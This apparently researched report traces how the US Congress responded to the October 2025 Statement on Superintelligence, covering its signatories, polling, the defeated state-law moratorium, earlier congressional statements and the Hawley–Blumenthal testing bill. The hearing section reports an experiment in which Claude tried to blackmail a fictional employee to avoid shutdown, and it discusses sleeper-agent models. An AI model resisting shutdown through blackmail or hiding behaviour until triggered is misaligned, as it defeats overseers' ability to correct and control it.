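# How the US Congress Received the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

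## What did the Statement ask for, and how can Congress answer an open letter?

The Statement on Superintelligence is an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from new technologies, published it on 22 October 2025. The first signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

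An open letter has no legal force, but the US Congress is better placed than most legislatures to turn the demand into law because OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta are all American companies. The timing did not look promising, as the Trump administration backed fast AI development. Axios' news story on the release, *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence*, described AI "doomers" as having lost their foothold with US policymakers.

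### One sentence, two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls in a single sentence for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would be lifted only once there is both "strong public buy-in" and a broad consensus among scientists that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control.

Both conditions must be met before the prohibition is lifted, so it would stay if nearly all AI scientists came to think that a company could build superintelligence safely but the public still disliked the idea. The prohibition has no expiry date, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to build superintelligence. Scientists would also have to agree before the system was built, which is harder than agreeing on test results from a finished one.

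The Statement's short preamble is positive about AI tools but lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction. Its stated purpose is "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, so that people who hold this view also know that others hold it. The Statement could therefore achieve part of its purpose without any action by legislators.

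The Statement's preamble defines superintelligence strictly, as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, by FLI's press contact, Chase Hardin (2026), uses a looser definition, with "most" tasks in place of "essentially all" and no "significantly". (The release came out on 22 October 2025, although FLI's website now dates it 27 March 2026.) An AI that beat every human at most tasks but stayed poor at the rest would count as superintelligence under the press release but not under the Statement. Anyone drafting a bill has to choose a definition, and the bills in Congress define the term in their own ways.

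The sentence leaves out nearly everything else a law would need. It does not specify who should impose the prohibition, whether Congress, a federal agency or a group of governments acting by treaty. It sets no penalties and gives no method for measuring "strong" buy-in or a "broad" consensus, which might be judged by a survey of researchers or a vote of the national academies. "Development" is probably the hardest word to define. It might cover only a final training run that a company expects to produce superintelligence, or it might also include the ordinary research that makes such a run possible.

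The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, read it narrowly in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He took it to forbid actions with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence, while allowing other AI work to continue. On that reading, the prohibition would restrict more work the closer superintelligence is. Mowshowitz noted that the loudest critics thought it was years away, so by their own estimate a reasonable version would barely affect the industry for now.

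Signatories disagreed about whether they had signed a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in a press release: "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. In the same press release, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that experts "want to ban it". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called the Statement a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban". Russell has a point, because the text sets two conditions under which development could go ahead. Until those are met, though, a company that wanted to build superintelligence would in practice face a ban. The ambiguity is convenient for politicians, since a member of Congress who dislikes the word "ban" can describe the same sentence as a safety test like those new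 medicines must pass.

The Statement's lack of detail drew the sharpest criticism. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who had served in the Trump White House, argued that any worked-out version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Ball thought that stopping superintelligence everywhere would require a global body with enormous power, and did not see how existing research could continue under an "until proven safe" rule. Tegmark answered that people rightly called for an end to child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball replied that child labor laws are far easier to carry out. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported a similar defense from the writer Scott Alexander and others, who argued that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details later.

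Both sides have a case. A member of Congress can agree with a goal in a speech without settling any of Ball's questions, but has to settle most of them to write a bill.

### The two letters of 2023

In March 2023, FLI published a more specific open letter, which asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. The labs largely ignored it, as Axios noted when the 2025 Statement appeared. Mowshowitz thinks the pause letter did lasting damage, because opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who raises the dangers of advanced AI, including people who never wanted a pause.

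Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which contained no policy proposals. It opened with the words "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, which was easy to do because it required nothing specific of them.

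The 2025 Statement asks for more than the extinction statement, because it names a policy, but less than the pause letter, because it does not restrict today's AI systems. This makes it awkward for Congress, since it is too specific for a member to welcome as a general expression of concern but too vague to introduce as a bill.

### How many people signed

Axios counted more than 800 signatures at release. By that evening the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was advertising over 15,000, and Mowshowitz saw 32,214 while writing about the Statement. FLI's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* gave the figure at the end of October 2025 as almost 65,000, which its title rounds up. The next month's newsletter (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reported more than 120,000.

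Later signature counts conflict. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) showed 134,015 signatures in the list of open letters on its website. In July 2026 the Statement's own page showed 71,390, of which 5,000 came through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. FLI verifies email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has people review the signatures, so one page may show the count before these checks and the other the count after, but this is a guess. The safe figure is "more than 70,000".

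Which number is right probably matters little to Congress, because legislators care about voters in their own state or district, and neither total shows how many signatories live there.

### The poll that came with it

FLI also released a poll, which is more directly relevant to politicians. The full report is *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) by Bryson Gillette, the public affairs firm that ran the survey. The firm questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The questions were about "Superhuman AI", described as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the Statement's definition. Respondents also read that some companies intend to build such systems, that supporters expect enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme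 risks.

Three numbers from this poll turn up again and again: 64%, 73% and 5%.

The 64% combines two answers to a question on how superhuman AI should be developed. Of those surveyed, 30% said nobody should ever develop it, and about 34% said it should be developed only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. So nearly half of the 64% wanted something stricter than the Statement, which allows for the prohibition to end.

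A separate question also came out at 64%. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) explains that this was the share supporting an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until its developers prove it safe. This is the 64% that Axios reported.

Of the respondents, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, while 12% opposed strong regulation. Respondents could support several approaches at once, and 64% backed an immediate pause. The 73% and 64% add up to 137%, so at least 37% must have backed both. That looks more like a general wish for caution than a considered choice between policies.

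The 5% are those who wanted development "as quickly as possible". Hardin presented them as the only supporters of the "current status quo", and Tegmark inferred that the other 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result. Bryson Gillette classed 16% of adults as "bought in" on superhuman AI, including about 11% who were content to leave development to normal business processes, which they might well consider the status quo. Another 16% had ambiguous views.

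With those corrections, the poll is still decent evidence that most American adults did not want superhuman AI under the conditions of late 2025. It is weaker evidence that they wanted Congress to outlaw it, because people can think something should not happen without wanting a federal law against it. The Future of Life Institute's later survey, *New Poll* (2026), came closer to measuring support for a law. It presented pairs of opposing statements to 1,004 likely voters in February 2026. According to the results published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles from a coalition of advocacy groups, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited, again with a condition for ending the prohibition.

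In the first poll, the 64% who were wary of superhuman AI had much the same mix of ideologies as adults overall, while the small group of enthusiasts leaned Republican (47%). So a member of either party could have taken up the Statement's demand without obviously defying their voters.

### From silence to a vote

A bill has a number, a committee and, sometimes, a date for a vote. An open letter on a website has none of these, and no rule obliges a member of Congress to respond to it. Those who do respond can choose among acts that commit them to very different degrees. From weakest to strongest:

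| Response | What the legislator does | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Puts nothing on record about the Statement | Nothing |
| Remark | Mentions it in a speech, hearing, interview or post | Only the words used |
| Quotation in findings | Introduces a bill whose opening reasons quote it | The bill's own aims, which may differ from the Statement's |
| Endorsement | Says publicly that the Statement's demand is right | The demand, in general terms |
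| Signature | Signs the Statement | Its exact text, with both conditions |
| Cosponsorship | Formally adds their name to a bill that would carry out such a demand | Specific legal wording |
| Vote | Votes for such a bill in committee or on the floor | A decision that can help make law |

Silence is the hardest response to interpret. A member who says nothing may oppose the Statement, but may just as easily have never heard of it or had other things to do. Silence is also the norm in Congress on AI policy. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, told the trade outlet MeriTalk that Congress had made little progress on AI since its bipartisan task force on the subject, apart from the Take It Down Act, a law against sharing intimate images without consent.

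Mowshowitz listed a remark by Beyer among comments by signers. Beyer said that developers and policymakers "must consider the potential danger of artificial superintelligence" that the signatories had raised. In that comment, he did not call for a prohibition or mention signing anything.

Many bills open with findings, a section that begins "Congress finds the following" and lists facts and opinions in support of the bill. The binding provisions come later, in sections which provide that a company "shall" do something or that an agency "may" issue a fine. Findings contain no commands, so nobody can break them and no agency can enforce them. If the bill becomes law, a court may consult the findings to interpret an unclear passage, but judges need not accept them. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down part of the Violence Against Women Act even though Congress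 had supported it with extensive findings. Most bills never become law, so their findings remain the opinion of the sponsor and any cosponsors.

A quotation in a bill's findings ranks below an endorsement, even though writing a bill takes far more work than making a remark, because a member who endorses the Statement has agreed with what it asks for. A member who quotes it might only be using it as evidence that experts are worried, in a bill that merely orders a study.

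Signing goes further, because a signatory endorses the whole text. Sitting members sometimes sign such letters. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, signed the 2023 extinction statement. Cosponsoring a bill is stronger still because it attaches a member's name to legal text, although it requires little of the member, who can withdraw later. Introducing the bill is somewhat stronger than cosponsoring it. A vote is the strongest and rarest response. A committee chair or party leader has to schedule it, and a voice vote doesn't record how each member voted.

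The ranking measures commitment, not whether the Statement prompted it. A passing remark that names the Statement is a direct response, even if a weak one, while a bill that asks for much the same thing can come from people who reached the idea independently. The office of Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, for example, announced his bill with Representative Greg Casar of Texas to pause the development of increasingly powerful AI and ban systems that humanity cannot fully control. The bill commits its sponsors to far more than Beyer's comment commits him, but only the comment refers to the people who signed the Statement.

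## Who signed, and what standing did they have in Congress?

No sitting senator or representative appears to have signed the Statement. The best evidence is the Future of Life Institute's own newsletter from the end of October 2025, which highlighted prominent political signatories. The only members of Congress it mentioned were "seven former Members of Congress from both sides of the aisle". The Associated Press's release-day report, which ran as Broadband Breakfast's *Prince Harry, Meghan Join Call for Ban on Development of AI 'Superintelligence'*, also listed only former members of the US Congress, along with several British and European parliamentarians.

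That is not a check of every name, and a member who signed quietly in 2026 would be easier to miss than one who signed at launch. But the evidence that no sitting member had signed in October 2025 is fairly strong, because a sitting member would have been the most useful name FLI could show to other members. The Center for AI Safety understood this in 2023. Its *Statement on AI Risk*, which warned of extinction, lists Representative Ted Lieu seventh, one place above Bill Gates.

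Don Beyer is the only member of Congress who might appear to have signed, because of where Mowshowitz placed his comment, but he probably didn't. He credited the warning to "these leading thinkers", which would be an odd way to describe a group that included him.

### Seven former members

Only one of the seven former members is easy to identify. Mowshowitz saw the name Joe Crowley among the first ten on the Statement's front page, next to Susan Rice and Mike Mullen. This is presumably the New York Democrat who served in the House from 1999 to 2019 and chaired the House Democratic Caucus for his last two years there. Crowley lost a 2018 primary to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and then joined Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm that lobbies Congress.

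FLI did not name the other six in its newsletter or its launch press release. The Associated Press and Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* also mentioned former members without naming any, though Gizmodo added that they came from both parties. Their names, chambers, years of service and party balance therefore remain unconfirmed. FLI's description would fit six Democrats and one Republican as well as a nearly even split.

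Former members know the staff and procedures, and old colleagues tend to return their calls, but former members cannot introduce bills or vote. If any of the seven lobbied former colleagues about the Statement, neither they nor FLI publicized it.

### Officials, pastors and scientists

Mullen, a retired admiral, chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. The chairman is the president's senior military adviser and regularly testifies to the armed services committees, so longer-serving members of both parties would have known him from hearings. But much of Congress has turned over since he retired in 2011.

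Rice had held office more recently, as director of Joe Biden's Domestic Policy Council, but her standing was mostly among Democrats. In 2012, she withdrew from consideration for secretary of state because Republican senators opposed her. In the launch press release, neither Rice nor Mullen gave a reason for signing.

Two less famous security officials explained their views. Jon Wolfsthal, a senior director at the National Security Council under Obama, wrote about AGI rather than superintelligence. As Hardin quoted him, a technology that might escape human control "must not be unleashed" until its developers and funders know that it cannot. This differs from the Statement in a way that would matter when drafting a bill, because a rule against unleashing a system could still let a company build one and keep it in the lab. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, had testified to a House committee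 in June 2025, making him one of the few signatories who had recently spoken to members about the subject in person. He argued that if researchers warn of extinction and tech leaders build bunkers, the rest of us should listen.

The evangelical signatories could reach Republicans in a way that most AI researchers cannot. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes Johnnie Moore as one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, and cites his signature as further evidence of strong concern on the religious right. Transformer disclosed that FLI donates to its publisher. Walter Kim leads the National Association of Evangelicals, which represents tens of thousands of churches.

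Moore and Kim raised somewhat different objections. Moore called superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary" as well as dangerous, and someone who believes that has little reason to lift the prohibition once scientists are satisfied. Kim objected to racing ahead "without clear and morally informed parameters", and a member of Congress could meet that objection with regulation well short of a ban.

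Among the scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had both testified to a Senate subcommittee in 2023. Bengio's reasons closely match the Statement's two conditions. He expected AI to surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within a few years, and wanted researchers first to work out how to design systems that cannot harm people, whether by accident or through misuse. He also wanted the public to have a much stronger say. Scientists this prominent can get a hearing in Congress, but they don't bring voters with them, and the industry can send its own experts. None of the heads of the leading AI companies signed. Tegmark told the Associated Press that he had written to the chief executives of all the major US developers but hadn't expected them to sign.

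In the same interview, Tegmark said he wanted the letter to make racing to build superintelligence so disreputable that Washington would intervene. On this theory, the signatories could influence politicians without lobbying them, by making opposition look respectable across a wide enough range of people. Prince Harry and the musician will.i.am could therefore help too, despite having no particular standing in Congress.

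### Bannon, Beck and the Republican base

Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck drew their standing from their audiences, who vote in Republican primaries. The Associated Press described their presence on the list as an attempt by FLI to appeal to Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement, at a time when Trump's own staff wanted looser AI rules.

Neither man gave a reason in the launch press release, but Bannon's views were already well known. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that he had spent more than a year warning MAGA supporters that AI could devastate jobs. In July 2025 he told The Verge that he was "not against AI", only against unregulated AI in the hands of four men he distrusted: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser. These complaints are about jobs and power more than extinction, and both appear in the Statement's preamble.

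Bannon was also the only signatory who could plausibly claim to have helped change the outcome of a recent Senate vote on AI.

### The campaign against the state-law moratorium

The state-law moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposed the idea in 2024, and House Republicans put it into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill that carried much of Trump's agenda. Few people noticed, and Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reported that opposition picked up only after the House had passed the bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, admitted on 3 June 2025 that she hadn't known the provision was there, and threatened to vote no if the bill came back from the Senate with it still included.

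The Senate's version was milder. States that regulated AI would lose access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025). In the last weekend of June, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, until then the provision's most outspoken Republican critic, made a deal with its sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas. They cut the ten years to five and exempted certain state child-safety laws, which seemed to settle the fight. One commentator responded to the deal by lamenting that the AI safety movement kept losing every major policy fight, but had to take that back within a day (Transformer, *Who really won the moratorium fight?*).

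Tina Nguyen reconstructed the events of Monday 30 June for The Verge in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. At 8 a.m., Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs an advocacy group called the Article III Project, phoned Bannon and asked for the first hour of his daily show, *War Room*. Bannon had thought the matter was settled and needed persuading. Davis told him the compromise was worse than the original. They then spent hours on air attacking "AI amnesty" and urging listeners to contact their senators. Davis said 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts as a result.

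Off air, Bannon called Blackburn and promised that his audience would back her with as many calls and texts as she needed. Trump had reportedly approved the compromise over the weekend, and Davis asked the White House to keep the president quiet.

Around 6 p.m. Bannon announced on *War Room* that Blackburn had left the deal, while a Republican aide was still telling reporters she had not. Blackburn confirmed her exit two hours later, and at 9 p.m. she filed an amendment to strike the provision, with Democrat Maria Cantwell of Washington as cosponsor. Lobbyists for the moratorium waited overnight for a statement from Trump that would give Republicans a reason to hold firm, but he made none before the Senate voted at about 4 a.m.

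The Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to strike the moratorium on 1 July 2025 (record vote 363), according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. Cruz voted to strike it, although it was his own provision.

The 99 votes to strike the provision are a poor measure of how many senators anyone persuaded. Republicans held 53 seats. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus favored striking the provision, and Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul joined them, which made the count 50–50. The amendment would have failed on a tie unless Vice President JD Vance supported it. Susan Collins of Maine then signed on, which made 51. The other 49 Republicans were choosing whether to back a provision that had already lost, and 48 of them voted to strike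 it. The campaign's effect therefore depends mostly on how much it influenced Blackburn's decision, along with Collins's decision and Trump's silence.

Republican staffers and conservative tech lobbyists told Nguyen that the reversal was entirely due to Bannon and Davis. Jason Van Beek, FLI's chief government affairs officer, more or less agreed, saying that it "basically went down" as they described it. Van Beek had no obvious reason to flatter the two men, and his remark also shows that FLI knew what Bannon's audience could do long before Bannon signed its Statement.

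A spokesperson for Blackburn disputed that Bannon had talked her out of the deal. Blackburn's explanation, in a statement to MeriTalk, was that the compromise failed the people who most needed protection, and that Congress should pass federal laws on children's safety and privacy before blocking state ones. This was consistent with her earlier criticism. Much of the story also comes from Bannon and Davis themselves, including the figure of 9,000 contacts, an average of 90 per senator.

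Other people had been pressing the Senate for weeks. Nguyen counted 37 state attorneys general and 17 governors who had written to Republican leaders. A majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, backed the governors' letter, according to the Nashville public radio station WPLN. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, said it had helped organize 260 state legislators and over 130 advocacy groups, and collect more than 25,000 petitions from voters. Some Republicans also objected because they valued their own states' AI laws, and others because they feared for popular internet grants, Axios (2025) reported.

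Most likely, this wider opposition made the provision vulnerable, and Bannon and Davis added the final pressure on the decisive day. Even if Blackburn would have made the same decision without them, Bannon knew about it two hours before she announced it. Probably no one else who signed the Statement had shown that much access to a senator on an AI vote.

### Why a prohibition is harder

The moratorium was already in the House's text, so its opponents had to pass an amendment to remove it. But this was unusually easy. The bill was moving under budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate decide by simple majority and gives senators a vote on their amendments. The leadership had a 4 July deadline and almost no votes to spare. Senators who voted to remove the moratorium gave up nothing else they wanted. According to Inside Privacy, the bill then passed the Senate 51–50, with Vance breaking the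 tie.

A prohibition on superintelligence would almost certainly have to pass as an ordinary bill, because reconciliation is for measures about spending and revenue. A committee would have to take it up, the House would have to pass it, and 60 senators would normally have to agree to end debate. Trump's silence had helped kill the moratorium, but a prohibition would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. Opponents need to win at only one of these points, and at several a chair or party leader can stop a bill by not acting on it. Trump's advisers were hostile. Shortly before the Statement came out, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had dismissed "existential risk" from AI, and Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" after one of its executives warned about the risks of AI.

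The coalition would have trouble too. After the vote, Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, observed that people agree more easily on what they don't want than on what they do. The senators and activists who defeated the moratorium had very different reasons. Davis worried about copyright, children and the censorship of conservatives. Cantwell wanted states to be able to fight robocalls and deepfakes. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she also looked forward to a federal framework that would accelerate American leadership in AI. That goal is close to the opposite of what the Statement asks for, yet she and Bannon both opposed the moratorium.

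The governors argued for the right of states to make their own laws. This argument does not support a federal prohibition, and a governor who took it seriously might well resist one.

### Did the same network press Congress on the Statement?

News coverage of the Statement's release describes Bannon only as a signatory, and no report has emerged of a *War Room* phone campaign on its behalf. In June, listeners could tell a senator to vote against a particular provision that same night, but in October there was no bill to support and no vote coming, so it is hard to see what callers would have asked for.

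In November 2025, the Trump administration and tech lobbyists tried to attach the moratorium on state AI laws to a defense bill. UnHerd (2025) listed Bannon among the opponents, along with Hawley, Paul and governors as far apart politically as Gavin Newsom of California and Ron DeSantis of Florida. A month after signing a call for a new prohibition, Bannon was again working to block the moratorium. In May 2026, he and more than 60 allies demanded that the government vet AI models before release, but they addressed the demand to Trump rather than Congress.

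## What had members of Congress said about superintelligence before the Statement?

Some members of Congress had worried about superintelligence for years before the Statement, and two senators had already introduced a bill that defined it. A later speech or bill therefore counts as a change only if it differs from what the same member said before 22 October 2025.

Most members had said little on record about superintelligence before the Statement. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a survey posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, used the AI model Claude to search for public statements on AI by every sitting member and found no substantial quotes from 151 of them. It counted roughly 20 members who took AGI seriously, though several of those seemed to care only about beating China to it. The survey mostly prints quotations without dates, so it is useful for identifying members who have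 spoken about AI but poor for measuring whether their views changed. It quotes Brad Sherman from a speech first given in 2007 and Bernie Sanders from December 2025, two months after the Statement.

### Brad Sherman's "pause and decide"

Sherman, a California Democrat, had been warning about AI the longest. According to his office's *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026), he first raised the subject in an earlier UCLA commencement address, which would have been in 2005. He set out his views at length in *Engineered Intelligence*, a keynote to a healthcare conference on 10 December 2007. He updated the text in October 2013, so some of the wording may date from then.

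He called engineered intelligence a more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons. He used the term for biology as well as computers, and one of his examples was a 2,000-pound mammal "designed to beat your grandkids on the LSAT". He expected intelligent computers to help people build still more intelligent ones. He pointed out that the last time a higher intelligence appeared, it was our own ancestors, and the Neanderthals fared badly.

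Sherman took some comfort in thinking that a machine could be intelligent without being "ambitious", by which he meant wanting to survive and acting on the world to do so. He had urged DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop computers that were as useful as possible but lacked self-awareness, or at least ambition.

The end of the speech is close to the Statement. Sherman thought that, with planning, people could enjoy the benefits of supercomputers and bioengineering without creating new levels of intelligence, and could "then pause and decide" whether to go further. FLI's sentence follows much the same order. But Sherman was predicting that this could work and didn't propose a law to enforce it. Instead, he asked for the best minds in philosophy, science, ethics and theology to start on the question at once.

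### Lieu and Obernolte ask what the threat is

Ted Lieu became more skeptical of new laws for a time. In 2023 he said that AI freaked him out, and he signed the extinction statement that May. By spring 2024 he was co-chairing the House's AI task force and told POLITICO that being scared of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, was not enough reason to legislate. He needed to know "what is the threat or the harm" that a law would stop. This was consistent with his signature, because the extinction statement proposed no policy.

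Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the task force, was more dismissive. In an April 2024 interview for the same POLITICO report, he called federal licenses for frontier AI "the wrong path". He said AI could do serious harm, but not through "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world".

POLITICO linked the declining concern about extreme risks in Congress to a lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta. Obernolte had spent months talking to IBM and its allies, though he may have reached the same view on his own. Whatever the cause, some members had already become less concerned before the Statement, so it would not be the only possible explanation for any later change in their views.

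Two other House Democrats were clearly worried, but *What Washington Says About AGI* does not date their remarks, so they are weak evidence of what the two men thought before the Statement. Don Beyer, who is studying for a master's degree in machine learning, said that Congress should not ignore thoughtful people like Geoffrey Hinton who feared the end of humanity, even if the chance was one in a thousand. Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist, said he had become much more worried over the previous five years. He compared AI algorithms to living organisms, which have evolved many deceptive strategies. Beyer had introduced a bill in December 2023, but it was a transparency measure that would have made developers of large models disclose more about them.

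### The hearing of 25 June 2025

Six days before the Senate's 99–1 vote on the moratorium on state AI laws, sixteen members of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party attended a hearing about why American AI must lead. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), contains more discussion of superintelligence than its title suggests.

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip that he said came from *The Matrix*, showing the last humans fighting "a rogue AI army". He defined AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention, a definition broad enough to include superintelligence. He said that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it is safe", so he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to conform to human values and obey the laws that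 apply to people.

The requirement in Krishnamoorthi's planned bill resembles the Statement's demand for proof of safety, except that it covered release rather than development. In practice the bill might have been stricter than it sounded. Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, objected that nobody knows how to make sure an AGI shares human values or obeys human laws. If regulators had insisted on proof, they could have kept AGI off the market indefinitely. We don't know how strict Krishnamoorthi meant to be. He had not introduced the bill when *You Get to Help the AGI Safety Act in Congress* appeared on LessWrong after the hearing, and he doesn't seem to have done so before the Statement.

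Mark Beall, a witness who later signed the Statement, told the committee that the United States was in two races. One was with China for economic, military and geopolitical advantage, which he wanted America to win through tighter controls on chips and technology, and faster deployment and less regulation at home. The other was the race to superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems whichever country built them.

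For the second race, Beall asked Congress to set up a classified program to measure the risks of weaponization and of humans losing control. He also suggested a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent. In writing, he told the committee more bluntly that nobody could win the superintelligence race, only survive it, and that a treaty might be necessary. He didn't ask Congress to prohibit anything.

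Beall's distinction would let a member be both hawkish on China and cautious about superintelligence. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, came closest to using it. She cited his testimony and called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats "that we face right now". She asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could produce an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with. But she had used most of her five minutes on agency budgets and infrastructure, so she had to request the answers in writing.

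Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI. As he understood it, these systems would soon be able to write their own rules, sometimes in ways "that we can't control". Yet he wanted to know how the United States could harness this while denying it to China. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, answered that nobody would want an AI system to design its successor if it occasionally tries blackmail.

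Moran then asked Beall what red line China must not cross. Beall said it was the point where an AGI-level system could build its own successors, and he did not limit the danger to Chinese systems. Moran said "I absolutely agree" and, a moment later, that America had to win this race, without mentioning any tension between the two positions.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail a fictional employee to avoid being switched off, and asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies study this behavior and publish what they find. Dunn then asked about Chinese systems that might behave well for six months and then change. Clark confirmed that such "sleeper agents" were possible and very hard to detect, and Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt a lot better. Dunn also shared another witness's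 concern about overregulation.

Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, called for the United States to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, roughly the opposite of what the Statement would ask for. He said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. Seth Moulton of Massachusetts hoped for an international agreement, like the Geneva Conventions, to limit the most extreme uses of AI. Ro Khanna of California asked whether some high-risk systems should face mandatory outside checks. Clark thought such a requirement would be premature until experts had agreed on the tests.

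Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described a level of awareness at the hearing that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". Mowshowitz welcomed some of the questions but complained that most of the talk was about beating China, and the transcript supports his complaint. Sixteen members of one committee are a small sample of Congress, but members of both parties were discussing loss of control in public four months before the Statement.

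### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

On 29 September 2025, 23 days before the Statement, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that dealt with superintelligence by name. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has all three of these characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

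- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, toward broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially modify or enhance itself in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

The bill's definition requires much less ability than the Statement's. An AI that only equaled people at most tasks would be capable enough, and many researchers would call that AGI. But the bill also requires autonomy and a capacity for self-modification, which the Statement doesn't mention. So a system that could outthink everyone but not modify itself would meet the Statement's definition of superintelligence but not the bill's.

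A developer's duties would depend on how much computing power it uses for training, not on this definition. A developer using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a system would have to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over its code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns during training). These duties would begin when the developer takes steps to start a training run. A developer that didn't comply could not deploy the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

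The department would offer classified testing, including attacks by experts as skilled as sophisticated malicious actors. It would use the tests to estimate how likely a system is to escape control, deceive its operators, threaten critical infrastructure or become a weapon for an adversary. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

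The bill would not prohibit superintelligence. A developer that joined the program could train any model and use it internally, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company. The bill also sets no pass mark. To release a model, a developer must only take part and supply information, so it could apparently still sell a model that did alarmingly badly.

The bill would have officials assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and, if that seemed likely, draw up options "for preventing or managing" its development, possibly including nationalization. Hawley and Blumenthal were willing to consider preventing superintelligence before FLI called for a prohibition, but they left that decision to a later Congress.

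The trade blog Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the bill gives the department no power to regulate AI, but argued that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is regulation in practice and would certainly grow. The bill also provides no new money, which would make ambitious testing difficult. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), approved of the bill. In ARI's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, he said that if Silicon Valley was right that AI could surpass human intelligence, Congress needed to get serious about oversight.

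The testing program looks a lot like the one Beall had requested in June. Both are classified and focus on loss of control and weaponization. That could be a coincidence, but either way, the idea was circulating in Congress well before October.

### Sanders on jobs, and on control

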